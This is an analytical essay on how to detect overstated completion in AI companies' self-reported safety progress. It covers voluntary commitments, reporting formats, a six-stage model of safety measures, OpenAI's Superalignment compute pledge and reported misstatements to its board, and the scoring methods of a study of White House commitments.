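# Detecting overstated completion in self-reported AI safety progress

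## Safety pledges and how companies report on them

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public promises to governments, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and guarding them against theft. The promises are voluntary, and most of what the public knows about whether the companies have kept them comes from the companies themselves. These self-reports usually contain status claims, which are statements that a measure is planned, in progress, implemented or completed. Overstated completion means reporting a measure at a later stage than it has reached. A company can make this error in good faith, and outsiders find it hard to distinguish an overstated claim from a true but undocumented one.

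Bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report security flaws, show how hard it can be to check whether a company has kept a pledge. In September 2023 Salesforce, a maker of business software, signed a set of commitments to the White House, including one to offer bounties for weaknesses in its AI systems or to add those systems to an existing bounty programme. About a year later Salesforce reported that it had put more than $18.9 million into its bug bounty programme, which protects its "technology offerings". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found no statement from the company that the programme paid for flaws in its AI, and gave no credit for the claim. Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists bug bounties among the company's ways of testing AI, which suggests that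 the programme covers AI but does not establish what it pays for. On that evidence the claim is unsupported, though it may have been true.

### The White House commitments

The White House gathered signatures in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple signed alone in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* is a three-page text with eight promises:

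1. Red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find out how it fails or does harm. Staff and outside experts are both to take part, and the risks to cover include biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.
2. Work towards sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protection of unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies them has the model.
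4. Bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses, or a place for AI systems in an existing bounty programme.
5. Watermarks or provenance data by which users can recognise AI-made sound and images.
6. A public report on each significant new model, with its abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety test results.
7. Research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
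8. Development of AI for large problems such as cancer and climate change, along with support for teaching students and workers about the technology.

A scope clause limits the promises that concern particular models. In the July 2023 version, they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the named examples. In the September version, they applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. A company could therefore release a less powerful model without publishing a report on it and still keep its promises.

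Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. On the day of the first announcement, Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller (2023) wrote in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Two years later, Wang and colleagues still found no mechanism for monitoring implementation or telling the public about it.

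The pledges most likely had no monitor because officials meant them as a stopgap and thought monitoring could wait for regulations. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes them as "an important bridge to government action", and the companies said they intended to keep to them until regulations on much the same issues took effect. President Biden issued an executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded, but nobody withdrew the commitments, which continued without a monitor.

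Even a monitor would have had trouble judging compliance, because the drafters set no test for when a company had done enough. The signatories also never promised to publish anything apart from the reports on new models, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A company could have an excellent insider-threat programme and say nothing about it in public, perhaps for good security reasons, without breaking its pledge.

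### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced a second set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Nine of the sixteen original signatories had already signed pledges at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service.

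*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as kept by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, commits its signatories to assess the risks of their most advanced models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they will stay below them. They promise not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep it below the thresholds. They also promise to assign staff and resources to the work and to be open about implementation, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share details they cannot publish with trusted parties, such as their home governments. The commitment on outside checking is weak, since companies agree only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether they follow their own rules.

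Each signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to show how it had met the commitments. This gave outsiders a named document and a date, which the White House text had not done for most of its promises, so trackers can say with some confidence which companies were late. But a framework is largely a plan, and publishing one does not show that the company has carried it out.

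A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. Most frameworks center on a conditional promise. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use a biological or chemical weapon, and tests how close its models come to having it. Once a model has that ability, the company must have stronger security and safeguards in place. If they are not ready, it holds back the release or, under some frameworks, stops development.

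METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight state conditions for halting development. The claim "we follow our safety framework" therefore means different things at different companies. It can also be ambiguous within a single company. Anthropic now has two frameworks, its voluntary policy and a separate one that it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and other legal requirements.

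### Where companies report progress

Companies report on all these promises in five main forms. The company always writes the text, but the forms differ in who else sees it before publication and what the company has to show.

| Form | Occasion | Outside check before publication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Release of a new model | None as a rule, though outside testers may supply results | Test results, in the company's summary |
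| Risk report | Every few months, at companies that publish them | Varies; outside reviewers may read it | An argument from tests and safeguards to a level of risk |
| Transparency or progress report | When the company chooses | None as a rule | Whatever the company selects |
| Survey answer | A request from a journalist or researcher | The person asking can press for more | Often a statement and nothing else |
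| Hiroshima report | An OECD questionnaire | No check on whether the answers are true | Written answers, with room for documentation |

System cards come closest to the model reports that the White House signatories promised. Anthropic publishes one with each new model family, covering abilities, known limits and the results of safety tests and red-teaming. A card can show that tests took place without showing how good they were. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, raised this problem with red-teaming, saying that outsiders knew neither the results nor exactly what the companies had been testing for.

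A risk report goes further because it requires the company to reach a conclusion. Anthropic says its risk reports cover threats, active safeguards, the overall level of risk, and its decision on whether to continue developing and deploying its models. It publishes them every three to six months and shares them with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board's members. It also makes them "subject to review by independent external parties", which could mean review before or after publication.

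Transparency and progress reports give companies the most freedom, including over what counts as an answer. Half of the sixteen White House signatories have published or said something about how they were meeting the commitments. Under the heading about watermarks in its summary, Salesforce reported more than 350 ethics reviews of its AI products and over 100 resulting standard guardrails, but did not mention a watermark. Meta counted its public releases of material about its models as information sharing, while Wang and colleagues were looking for sharing that went beyond what was already public. Both companies may have reported accurately while answering a somewhat different question from the one a checker would ask.

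Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page that the company last updated in July 2026, is better organised than most. It groups the company's actions by theme and names the related commitments under each. However, it opens with an account of how the company is "meeting and working towards" its commitments, and readers have to work out from each entry whether a commitment has been met or is still in progress. Sometimes this is easy. On watermarking, for example, Anthropic writes that it has followed the technology and is preparing to comply with coming laws, which clearly describes unfinished work.

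Journalists and researchers surveyed companies about their pledges because officials had not. On the first anniversary of the White House commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied briefly. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies about the same pledges and a separate accord on elections. In one email, which it later published, it asked Amazon for "a statement on your company's progress" (Brennan Center, 2025). A company can answer such a request with a statement alone. After the 2024 election FedScoop, a news site on government technology, asked all sixteen signatories whether they planned to keep the commitments under the new administration. Answers to that question describe companies' intentions and don't show how far any measure has progressed.

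### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The most formal of the five began as an attempt to monitor companies. In 2023 the G7, under Japan's presidency, agreed a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. The following year its members asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to develop ways to monitor how companies applied the code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the resulting questionnaire on 7 February 2025. Brookings, a think tank, counts 39 questions in seven sections, and the first round brought in 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

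The common questions make companies' answers easier to compare, but not more reliable. The OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before it publishes them, and that the submitting organisation is responsible for the content. Most of the questions begin with "how" or "what" and invite a description. A few call for a yes or a no. When asked whether it used incident reports to help identify risks, Salesforce answered only "yes". The first section ends with a field for further comments and "implementation documentation", which Salesforce used to thank the G7 and the OECD and to describe its business.

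Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the first question, on how the company classifies risks, by referring readers to Anthropic's own Transparency Hub. This avoids duplication, but it also means the answer can change after submission. The report dates from April 2025, while the page it refers to now describes policies from 2026. Salesforce's report has the opposite problem, since it repeats the red-teaming count from the previous September, although it dates the figure.

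Version 2.0 of the framework followed on 28 May 2026. The OECD designed it to attract more organisations, especially small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026).

### Who checks the claims

Because most of these documents are published without an outside check, readers have to check them afterwards, and they do so in four ways. Scorecard makers grade several companies on fixed indicators at one date, as Wang and colleagues did with thirty indicators and public documents up to the end of 2024. People who keep commitment trackers follow named pledges over time and record deadlines, changes and verdicts. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a simple tracker that lists which Seoul signatories have published a framework and which have not. Reviewers with inside access read company records or test models directly, on terms the company has agreed to. Law enforcers can act where a statute such as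 SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework. Of the four groups, only law enforcers don't depend on the company's goodwill or on what it chooses to publish.

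## What "done" means and when a claim overstates it

A company that says its insider-threat programme is "in place" could mean that executives have approved a policy, that engineers have finished the software, or that investigators work through alerts every day. A checker has to find out which of these the company meant before deciding whether the claim is true. Insider-threat programmes are a useful example because the White House signatories promised to protect their model weights from insiders (employees and contractors with legitimate access), and because outsiders can see almost none of the work.

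### Six stages of a safety measure

A measure can pass through six stages between the promise and the result, and each stage calls for different evidence.

| Stage | State of the insider-threat programme | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Announced | The company has promised in public to protect its weights from insiders | The dated statement |
| 2. Adopted as policy | An executive has approved written rules and put someone in charge | The signed policy, the name of the person in charge, a budget |
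| 3. Built | Engineers have set up access limits, logs and alerts, and the company has hired investigators | System settings, the list of people with access, the result of a trial alert |
| 4. In operation | The system covers real staff, and investigators handle real alerts | Recent logs and case files |
| 5. Operating as described over a period | Staff have followed the rules throughout, say, a year | Alerts, access requests and staff departures sampled from the whole year and compared with the policy |
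| 6. Achieving its aim | Insiders can't take the weights without someone stopping them | Exercises in which trusted testers try to copy the weights, and records of real incidents |

Outsiders can confirm the first stage, and the second if the company publishes its policy. From the third stage on, the company holds the evidence, and publishing much of it would help a thief. Unless an outsider reads it in confidence, the public has to take the company's word.

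The fourth and fifth stages look alike to someone who visits for a day. Suppose the policy requires the company to cut off people's access within 24 hours of their leaving. If a checker samples 40 departures from across the year and finds that the company met the limit in 31, then the programme exists and people run it, but it does not work as described. This is why auditors test the design of a control separately from its operation.

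A programme can also follow all its rules and still fail. Alerts that respond only to large downloads will miss an employee who copies the weights in small pieces over several months. A year without a known theft is weak evidence of success, since an undetected theft would leave the same record. Staged thefts are better evidence, though they cover only the methods the testers thought of.

Companies don't always go through the stages in order. A small one may restrict access to its weights for years before anybody writes a policy, and a large one can slip back from the fifth stage to the third when its only investigator resigns. A status claim therefore needs a date, and it also needs a scope because the programme may cover one data centre and not another. Somebody with the right access could check the claim "Since March we have monitored access on every cluster that holds unreleased weights"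 in an afternoon. They couldn't do the same for "We have robust insider protections", which gives neither a date nor a scope.

The word "completed" suits only measures that end, such as publishing a report on a new model. An insider-threat programme is ongoing, so the most a company can truthfully report is that the programme has worked as described up to a certain date.

### The definition and its neighbours

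The stages are numbered from one to six, and a status claim overstates completion when it gives a higher stage than the measure had reached on the date of the claim. For example, a company overstates its progress by two stages if it calls its programme operational (stage four) when it has a policy but engineers are still installing the logs (stage two).

When parts of a measure have reached different stages, the whole measure is only as far along as its least advanced part. If monitoring runs in four of a company's five data centres, "monitoring is in operation" is an overstatement, while "monitoring is in operation in four of our five data centres" is accurate. This strict rule seems right for security, because a thief can target the one unmonitored data centre. For a measure such as staff training, where covering most of the staff brings most of the benefit, a checker might reasonably report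 just the percentage covered.

Companies rarely number their stages, and an ordinary word can cover more than one. "Implemented" might mean built or might mean in operation. If engineers have finished the system but nobody has switched it on, a checker who reads the word as "in operation" will find an overstatement, and the company can fairly object. It is fairer to assume the earliest stage that a reasonable reader could take the words to mean, and to record the claim as ambiguous. This rewards vague writing, so the checker should also ask the company which stage it meant. If the company won't answer, readers learn very little from the claim, whether or not it is true.

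Critics often confuse overstated completion with similar faults, most commonly with unsupported claims. Salesforce's claim about its bug bounties, for example, is unsupported because the public documents neither prove nor disprove it. A finding of overstatement needs positive evidence, such as a document, a witness or a test, that the work had reached only a lower stage than the company claimed.

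When a pledge is vague, the problem lies in the pledge rather than in later reports about it. If a company promises to "work towards" better protection against insiders, it keeps that promise by doing any work at all, so a later report that it is "meeting" the commitment can hardly be false.

Companies can also rewrite a pledge before it falls due. A company that promised to monitor all its staff might narrow the promise a month before the deadline to cover only people with direct access to the model weights, then truthfully report that it had finished. Critics can fairly object to the change, as they have when companies weakened pledges to pause development, but the status claim is accurate under the new text. The claim becomes an overstatement if the company says it kept the original promise.

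A measure can be finished and still not work. If the insider-threat programme runs exactly as described and a tester still manages to steal the weights, the claim that the programme is in operation remains true. "Our weights are safe from insiders" would be an overstatement, because it implies that the measure has reached the sixth stage.

A company can miss a pledge without overstating what it has done. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI has not published risk assessments it committed to publishing, including ones on loss of control. If the group is right, OpenAI has broken a promise, but it has overstated completion only if it also told people that the assessments were out.

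The definition sets no minimum size, so it includes minor cases, such as a company saying on Friday that a control was live when engineers switched it on the following Monday. Checkers therefore need to judge separately how serious an overstatement is, based on how many stages it spans, the share of the measure affected, how long the error stood, and whether anyone made a decision because of it.

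### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the computing power used to train and run AI). Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). In May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff.

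A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never come close to getting that much. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn, an editor at Fortune, that its quarterly budgets fell far short of 20% and that senior staff routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between budgets. One source thought the shortage went back to the team's first days. Others said it grew worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Sutskever lost his influence after Altman's return. Leike had already said publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

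All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, which weakens their evidence somewhat. But they had good reason to hide their names, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back vested equity from former staff who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the provision and the company had never used it. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

Two years later, in April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew, a business newsletter, the investigation put the team's actual share at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz on the "alleged deceptions and manipulations" that OpenAI staff had recorded in memos.

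These reports make it very likely that the team never had a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. It is less clear whether OpenAI was behind on its promise, because the company never gave the team a schedule. One of Kahn's sources described three ways of reading the pledge. The table below shows what each would have required, as a percentage of the computing that OpenAI's July 2023 capacity could do in a year.

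| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20% | 80% |
| 5% in every year | 5% | 20% |
| 1–2% in each of three years, the rest in the fourth | 1–2% | 20% |

Under the first reading, OpenAI would have had to provide four times as much as under either of the others. A team that received 1–2% in its first year was far behind on the first reading, well behind on the second, and on schedule on the third.

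The denominator causes nearly as much difficulty. "Secured to date" fixes it at what OpenAI had in July 2023, and Kahn's sources measured against that. The South China Morning Post paraphrased the pledge at the time as a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could be read to include every chip the company later bought. Tech Brew doesn't say what the 1–2% is a share of. If it is a share of everything OpenAI had in 2024, and that total had doubled since the announcement, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one, not far short of the 5% due on the second reading. But if it is a share of the number of chips, the team's older hardware gave it less computing power than the percentage implies.

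Under the third reading, OpenAI might have kept the promise if the team had lasted until the fourth year. But OpenAI closed the team in the first year, so it could not receive the full amount under any reading. OpenAI answered that it had never promised the computing power to the team. In a letter to US senators in the summer of 2024, it described a commitment of at least 20% to AI safety "over a multi-year period", for work across the company and "not just to a specific team". It added, "We continue to uphold this commitment." Altman posted the same message online.

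OpenAI has some support for this in its original announcement, which said "we expect many teams to contribute", as quoted by AIwire. But the announcement tied the computing power to one problem, controlling superintelligent systems, whereas the letter referred to AI safety in general, which could include much ordinary work on current products. The category may be even wider, since Altman told The New Yorker, according to Tech Brew, that OpenAI would continue to run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". If those count, the company could reach 20% without doing much of the research it announced in 2023.

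Under the definition, the 2023 announcement was a promise, and breaking a promise is different from overstating progress. The 2024 letter is the status claim, because "continue to uphold" means that OpenAI was already carrying out the measure. That claim is unsupported. The company gave no figures for its safety work as a whole, and Kahn's sources knew only about one team, so nobody outside can say whether it was true. OpenAI also appears to have rewritten the pledge well before it was due in July 2027, four years after the announcement. The case is famous as a company's failure to deliver on safety, but it is a rather poor example of overstated completion.

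### What OpenAI's board heard about GPT-4

The second case concerns claims Altman made inside the company, and its test of completion was much clearer. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed models and features before release. According to Tech Brew's account of the New Yorker investigation, OpenAI's former directors alleged that Altman had deceived them about safety protocols. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed dozens of insiders for a book on Altman, had reported the details earlier.

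*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting by the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to the same summary. In a 2024 podcast, Toner accused Altman more generally of giving OpenAI's board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*.

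If Hagey's account is right, Altman overstated completion for two of the three features. We can judge this without settling on a schedule or a denominator, because a committee either has or hasn't approved a feature by a given day. The claim would be wrong even if Altman made it innocently, for instance because he expected the other two approvals to follow or had misheard a colleague. Toner found the error, and as a director she had standing to ask what the committee had decided. A member of the public who read the same sentence in a system card could not have checked it.

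Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, and that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. According to Windows Central, one director heard about it from an employee after an OpenAI board meeting. This was a different kind of failure because, as far as the published accounts go, nobody told the directors that the safety board had approved the test, so there was no claim to overstate. The safety board was operating, but not as described, since a company could launch a test without going through it. Directors who knew only that the safety board existed would have overestimated how well it worked, even though nobody had told them anything false.

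In a third episode, Altman wrote in a Slack message that one of OpenAI's lawyers had told him a certain product needed no safety review. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, asked the lawyer, who denied having said it, according to Al-Sibai in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. *OpenAI #12*, a post by the blogger thezvi that is strongly critical of Altman, identifies the product as GPT-4 Turbo. Altman claimed an exemption here and an approval in the first episode, but either claim would lead a colleague to conclude that the company had dealt with the review and to stop asking about it.

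Murati repeated the story under oath in May 2026, in a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. When asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth about the lawyers, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The jury later rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so we can't infer from the verdict whether Murati's account was accurate.

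The evidence varies a good deal in quality. Sutskever's memos, which The New Yorker drew on, include a list of Altman's alleged habits that begins with "Lying". The list shows what Sutskever had concluded, but not what the joint safety board had approved. The Slack message is better evidence because it preserves what Altman wrote at the time, and the lawyer was the best-placed person to contradict it. The count of approvals comes from what Toner learned. Toner and Sutskever both voted to dismiss Altman, and Murati had given them material against him, so none of the three was a neutral witness. But their accounts agree, and Murati risked a penalty if she lied.

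OpenAI has responded to the criticism without saying whether the committee had approved one feature or three. After Toner's podcast, it told Fortune (2024) that it was "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues" and pointed to an outside review, which had found that the board did not dismiss Altman over "product safety or security". That finding concerns the board's reasons and doesn't settle the number of approvals. According to Tech Brew, the review produced no written report, so nobody can look up its findings. AI Directory reports that Altman responded to The New Yorker in an April 2026 blog post and admitted to mistakes, including avoiding conflict during the dispute with the board. Until somebody publishes the committee's records, overstatement remains the likelier explanation for the two missing approvals, though the evidence comes mostly from one side.

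### How overstatement happens without a lie

We can learn from both cases without assuming anything about Altman's character. Companies can overstate their progress in at least five ways even when everyone involved believes what they are saying.

The simplest way to overstate completion is to change the tense. On the day OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it wrote that it was "dedicating" the computing power, and AIwire and the South China Morning Post both repeated the present tense. The team had only just been formed, so the word could only describe an intention, but someone reading either article a year later would naturally have taken it to describe what was happening. The present tense is convenient in writing about safety policy because "we monitor access to model weights" can express a rule, a plan or a daily routine. Writers can avoid the problem by describing finished work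 in the past tense and giving a date.

Companies also report a part as the whole. They report three features as approved when only one was, or list a bounty programme for their products in general under a heading about AI. Often the sentence was accurate when first written. For example, an engineer writes that monitoring works on the main cluster, a colleague cuts "on the main cluster" to save space, and the published sentence implies that monitoring works across the entire company.

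Other overstatements come from citing a policy as proof of practice. A policy is easy to find and attach to an answer, whereas evidence of practice is scattered across logs and case files that few people can open. Someone answering a questionnaire about how a company protects its weights will probably look up the policy and summarise it. The India test shows how far practice can depart from the rules. An employee who accurately described the joint safety board's review process to an outsider that winter could still have misled the listener about what OpenAI and Microsoft were doing.

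Managers pass on reports that they have not verified, and a claim can become more inflated at each handover. Suppose a status report goes from an engineer to a team leader, then to a department head, the policy staff and finally the public, with a 5% chance at each of the four handovers that someone rounds "nearly done" up to "done". The chance that the public reads an inflated claim is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, even though each person is careful 19 times out of 20. The errors are unlikely to cancel out, since people have little reason to round down when reporting "done" closes an item and spares them another meeting. The claim that the lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo was false, and Murati would have passed it on to her staff in good faith if she had not asked the lawyer first.

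OpenAI's directors relied on the same kind of chain. Natasha McCauley, who served on the board until November 2023, testified in the Musk trial that the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman was telling them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A board that gets all its information from the chief executive can do little about such doubts except look for another source, which is roughly what Toner did.

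The last cause is the lack of an agreed test of completion, which makes all the others worse. OpenAI's researchers and its leadership could both sincerely believe they were right about the 20%, because nobody had written down what would count. The White House commitments had the same gap. Without an agreed test, people apply their own, and those responsible for the measure have a strong incentive to choose one they have already passed. A company can largely prevent this by deciding, when it makes the promise, which document or result will show that it has finished. This is easy to do at the start but much harder once the company has told the public that the work is under way.

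### Whether intent belongs in the definition

Some people would call an inaccurate claim made in good faith a mistake, and reserve the term "overstated completion" for companies that knew better. This fits ordinary morality. In thezvi's view, OpenAI's decision not to send GPT-4 Turbo to the joint safety board "was not crazy", and the serious wrong was misreporting what the lawyer had said. Intent also helps predict future behavior. An employee who misread a spreadsheet will probably be more careful next time, whereas an executive who tells each listener whatever is convenient will keep doing it. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Murati complained of this in her testimony, describing Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

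There is also a practical reason to label honest slips and deceit separately. If checkers use one label for both, newspapers will report both as deceit. Company lawyers will then advise their clients to publish less, since a company can't overstate its insider-threat programme if it says nothing about it. The public would lose many accurate claims along with a few false ones.

One reason to leave intent out of the definition is that a checker can rarely establish it. Leaked memos, Slack screenshots and sworn testimony have exposed OpenAI's internal conversations to scrutiny that few companies will ever face, and people still disagree about what Altman meant to do. By contrast, anyone with the committee's records could settle the number of approvals in a few minutes. Requiring proof of intent would leave nearly every case undecided, so the definition couldn't be used to count how often companies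 get their status claims wrong.

Intent also makes no difference to the people who rely on the claim. A government official who wrongly believes that a model's weights are protected will make the same bad decision whether the company lied or was careless. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify on nonprofit governance, applied a similar standard. Assuming the facts Musk's lawyer put to him, he said that Altman's failure to give the board complete and reliable information was unacceptable. He added that a board could not tolerate the release of a model without a safety review and with a false statement that it needed none, even if the model later proved safe.

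The strongest practical reason to leave intent out of the definition is that a test of intent rewards ignorance. If only knowing falsehoods count as overstatement, a manager who suspects that the monitoring system isn't finished is better off not asking. A definition based only on the claim and the facts gives that manager a reason to call the engineer before signing the report.

On balance, intent should stay out of the definition, and checkers should record it separately when they have evidence of it. They can address most of the legitimate worry about unfair headlines by describing the claim as overstated without calling the company dishonest, and by showing the company their finding before they publish. The company's response also provides some evidence about intent. A company that made an honest mistake can easily correct the claim and give the true stage. If it repeats the claim after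 seeing proof that it is wrong, good faith becomes much harder to believe.

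## How scorecards score claims and silence

Scorecard makers rely mainly on what companies publish, since they seldom have leaked memos or sworn testimony. They have to decide how far to trust a company's statement that a measure exists, and what to conclude when the company has made no statement. Wang and colleagues made these decisions more openly than most. They published a reason for every score they gave the White House signatories, so readers can work out how much of the result reflects the companies' conduct and how much comes from the scoring rules.

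### From eight pledges to 480 judgements

The researchers began by dividing the White House text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase quoted from the pledges. They split one sentence, in which the companies promise to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children, into four indicators. Scoring 16 companies on all 30 indicators took 480 judgements.

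For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship at the end of 2024, such as o1 for OpenAI and Phi-4 for Microsoft. They then collected blog posts, model cards, technical reports and policies. To find anything they had missed, they ran a script that queried Perplexity, an AI search service, about what each company had done under each indicator since the start of 2023, and read the pages it returned.

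The scorers accepted only what a company had deliberately published about itself by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company controls its score by choosing what to publish. The cut-off gave the first seven signatories about 17 months to act and Apple about five.

Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs separately, and each had to supply a source and a quotation. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. It got zero if the documents did not show this or if the search found nothing. When the two scorers disagreed, all four researchers discussed the case and settled on a score.

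In the table of scores, the companies earned 256 of the 480 points, a mean of 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 25 of 30 (83.3%) and Apple came last with 4 (13.3%). The abstract puts the mean at 52%, and the text and the table give different scores for several companies, including Microsoft, which has 83.3% in one and 73% in the other. The researchers most likely revised some scores and didn't update all of the text.

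The largest discrepancy concerns the pledge to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in the abstract, with eleven companies at zero, but 23% in the table. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which, as far as they knew, did not develop frontier models. In the table they gave it all three points by default, for a total of 11 out of 48, or 22.9%. In the abstract they counted it as zero, which gives 8 out of 48, or 16.7%. Leaving Palantir out is probably fairest and gives 8 out of 45, or 17.8%, which is close to the abstract's figure.

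The mean also depends on how finely the researchers divided each pledge. They split the pledge on public reporting into seven indicators and the one on bug bounties into two, so reporting counts three and a half times as much. If every pledge counts equally, the mean drops to 49% and Microsoft moves ahead of Google. The White House never ranked the pledges, so neither weighting is more correct.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, still scored higher after these adjustments. The six members averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership by itself earned a company two points for sharing information, which explains about 5 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The rest reflects what the companies published.

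### How far the two scorers agreed

The two scorers gave the same answer in 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6%. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, because two people who answered at random would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Wang and colleagues don't report how often each scorer said yes. If both did so about as often as the final scores, 53.3% of the time, then they would both say yes by chance in 28.4% of cases and both say no in 21.8%:

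Agreement expected by chance = 0.533² + 0.467² ≈ 0.502

Kappa = (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

The scorers therefore achieved about half of the agreement available beyond chance, a kappa of 0.51. The researchers call this "substantial", but the usual label is "moderate". The assumption about how often the scorers said yes makes little difference, since kappa would be 0.49 if each had said yes 60% of the time.

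The researchers discussed the remaining 117 cases. They attribute the disagreements to the vague wording of the pledges and the uneven detail in companies' documents, and both explanations are plausible. They also worked out many of their criteria during scoring, as disagreements came up. This probably made the final scores more consistent, but the researchers had already seen some of the evidence when they set those criteria.

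Another team scoring the same documents could easily change a company's score by two or three points. That would be enough to reorder Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which have 24, 23 and 22 points in the table, but not to close the 21-point gap between OpenAI and Apple.

### Where companies get too much credit

Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI received full marks for watermarking because their flagship models did not generate audio or images. Amazon received its point for audio in the same way. The researchers disclose that they awarded these points by default, and they report that the average watermarking score falls from 92.2% to 83.9% when they count only companies with something to watermark.

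They did not make the same correction to the overall scores. Counting Palantir's three points for weight security, the companies received 36 points by default. Without those points, they earned 220 of 444, or 49.5%. Palantir's own score falls from 14 out of 30 (47%) to 7 out of 23 (30%). Palantir also had the only perfect score for protecting model weights, so someone who looked only at the table might conclude that it protected them best. A mark of "not applicable" would have prevented this.

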